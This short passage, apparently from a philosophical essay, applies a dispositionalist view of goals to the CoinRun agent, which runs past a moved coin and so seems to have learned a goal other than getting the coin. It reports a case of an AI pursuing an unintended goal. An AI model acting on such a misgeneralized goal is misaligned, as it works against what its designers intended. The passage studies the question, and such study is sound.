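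For the CoinRun agent, the dispositionalist's answer about constitution is the most useful. The agent would run past a coin that had been moved, which counts strongly against saying that its goal was to get the coin, even if nobody ever moves one. Its dispositions don't settle which of some goals it has, but those goals differ only in levels it could never play. But none of the four positions treats the agent's own bias as the reason that running past the coin is a mistake.
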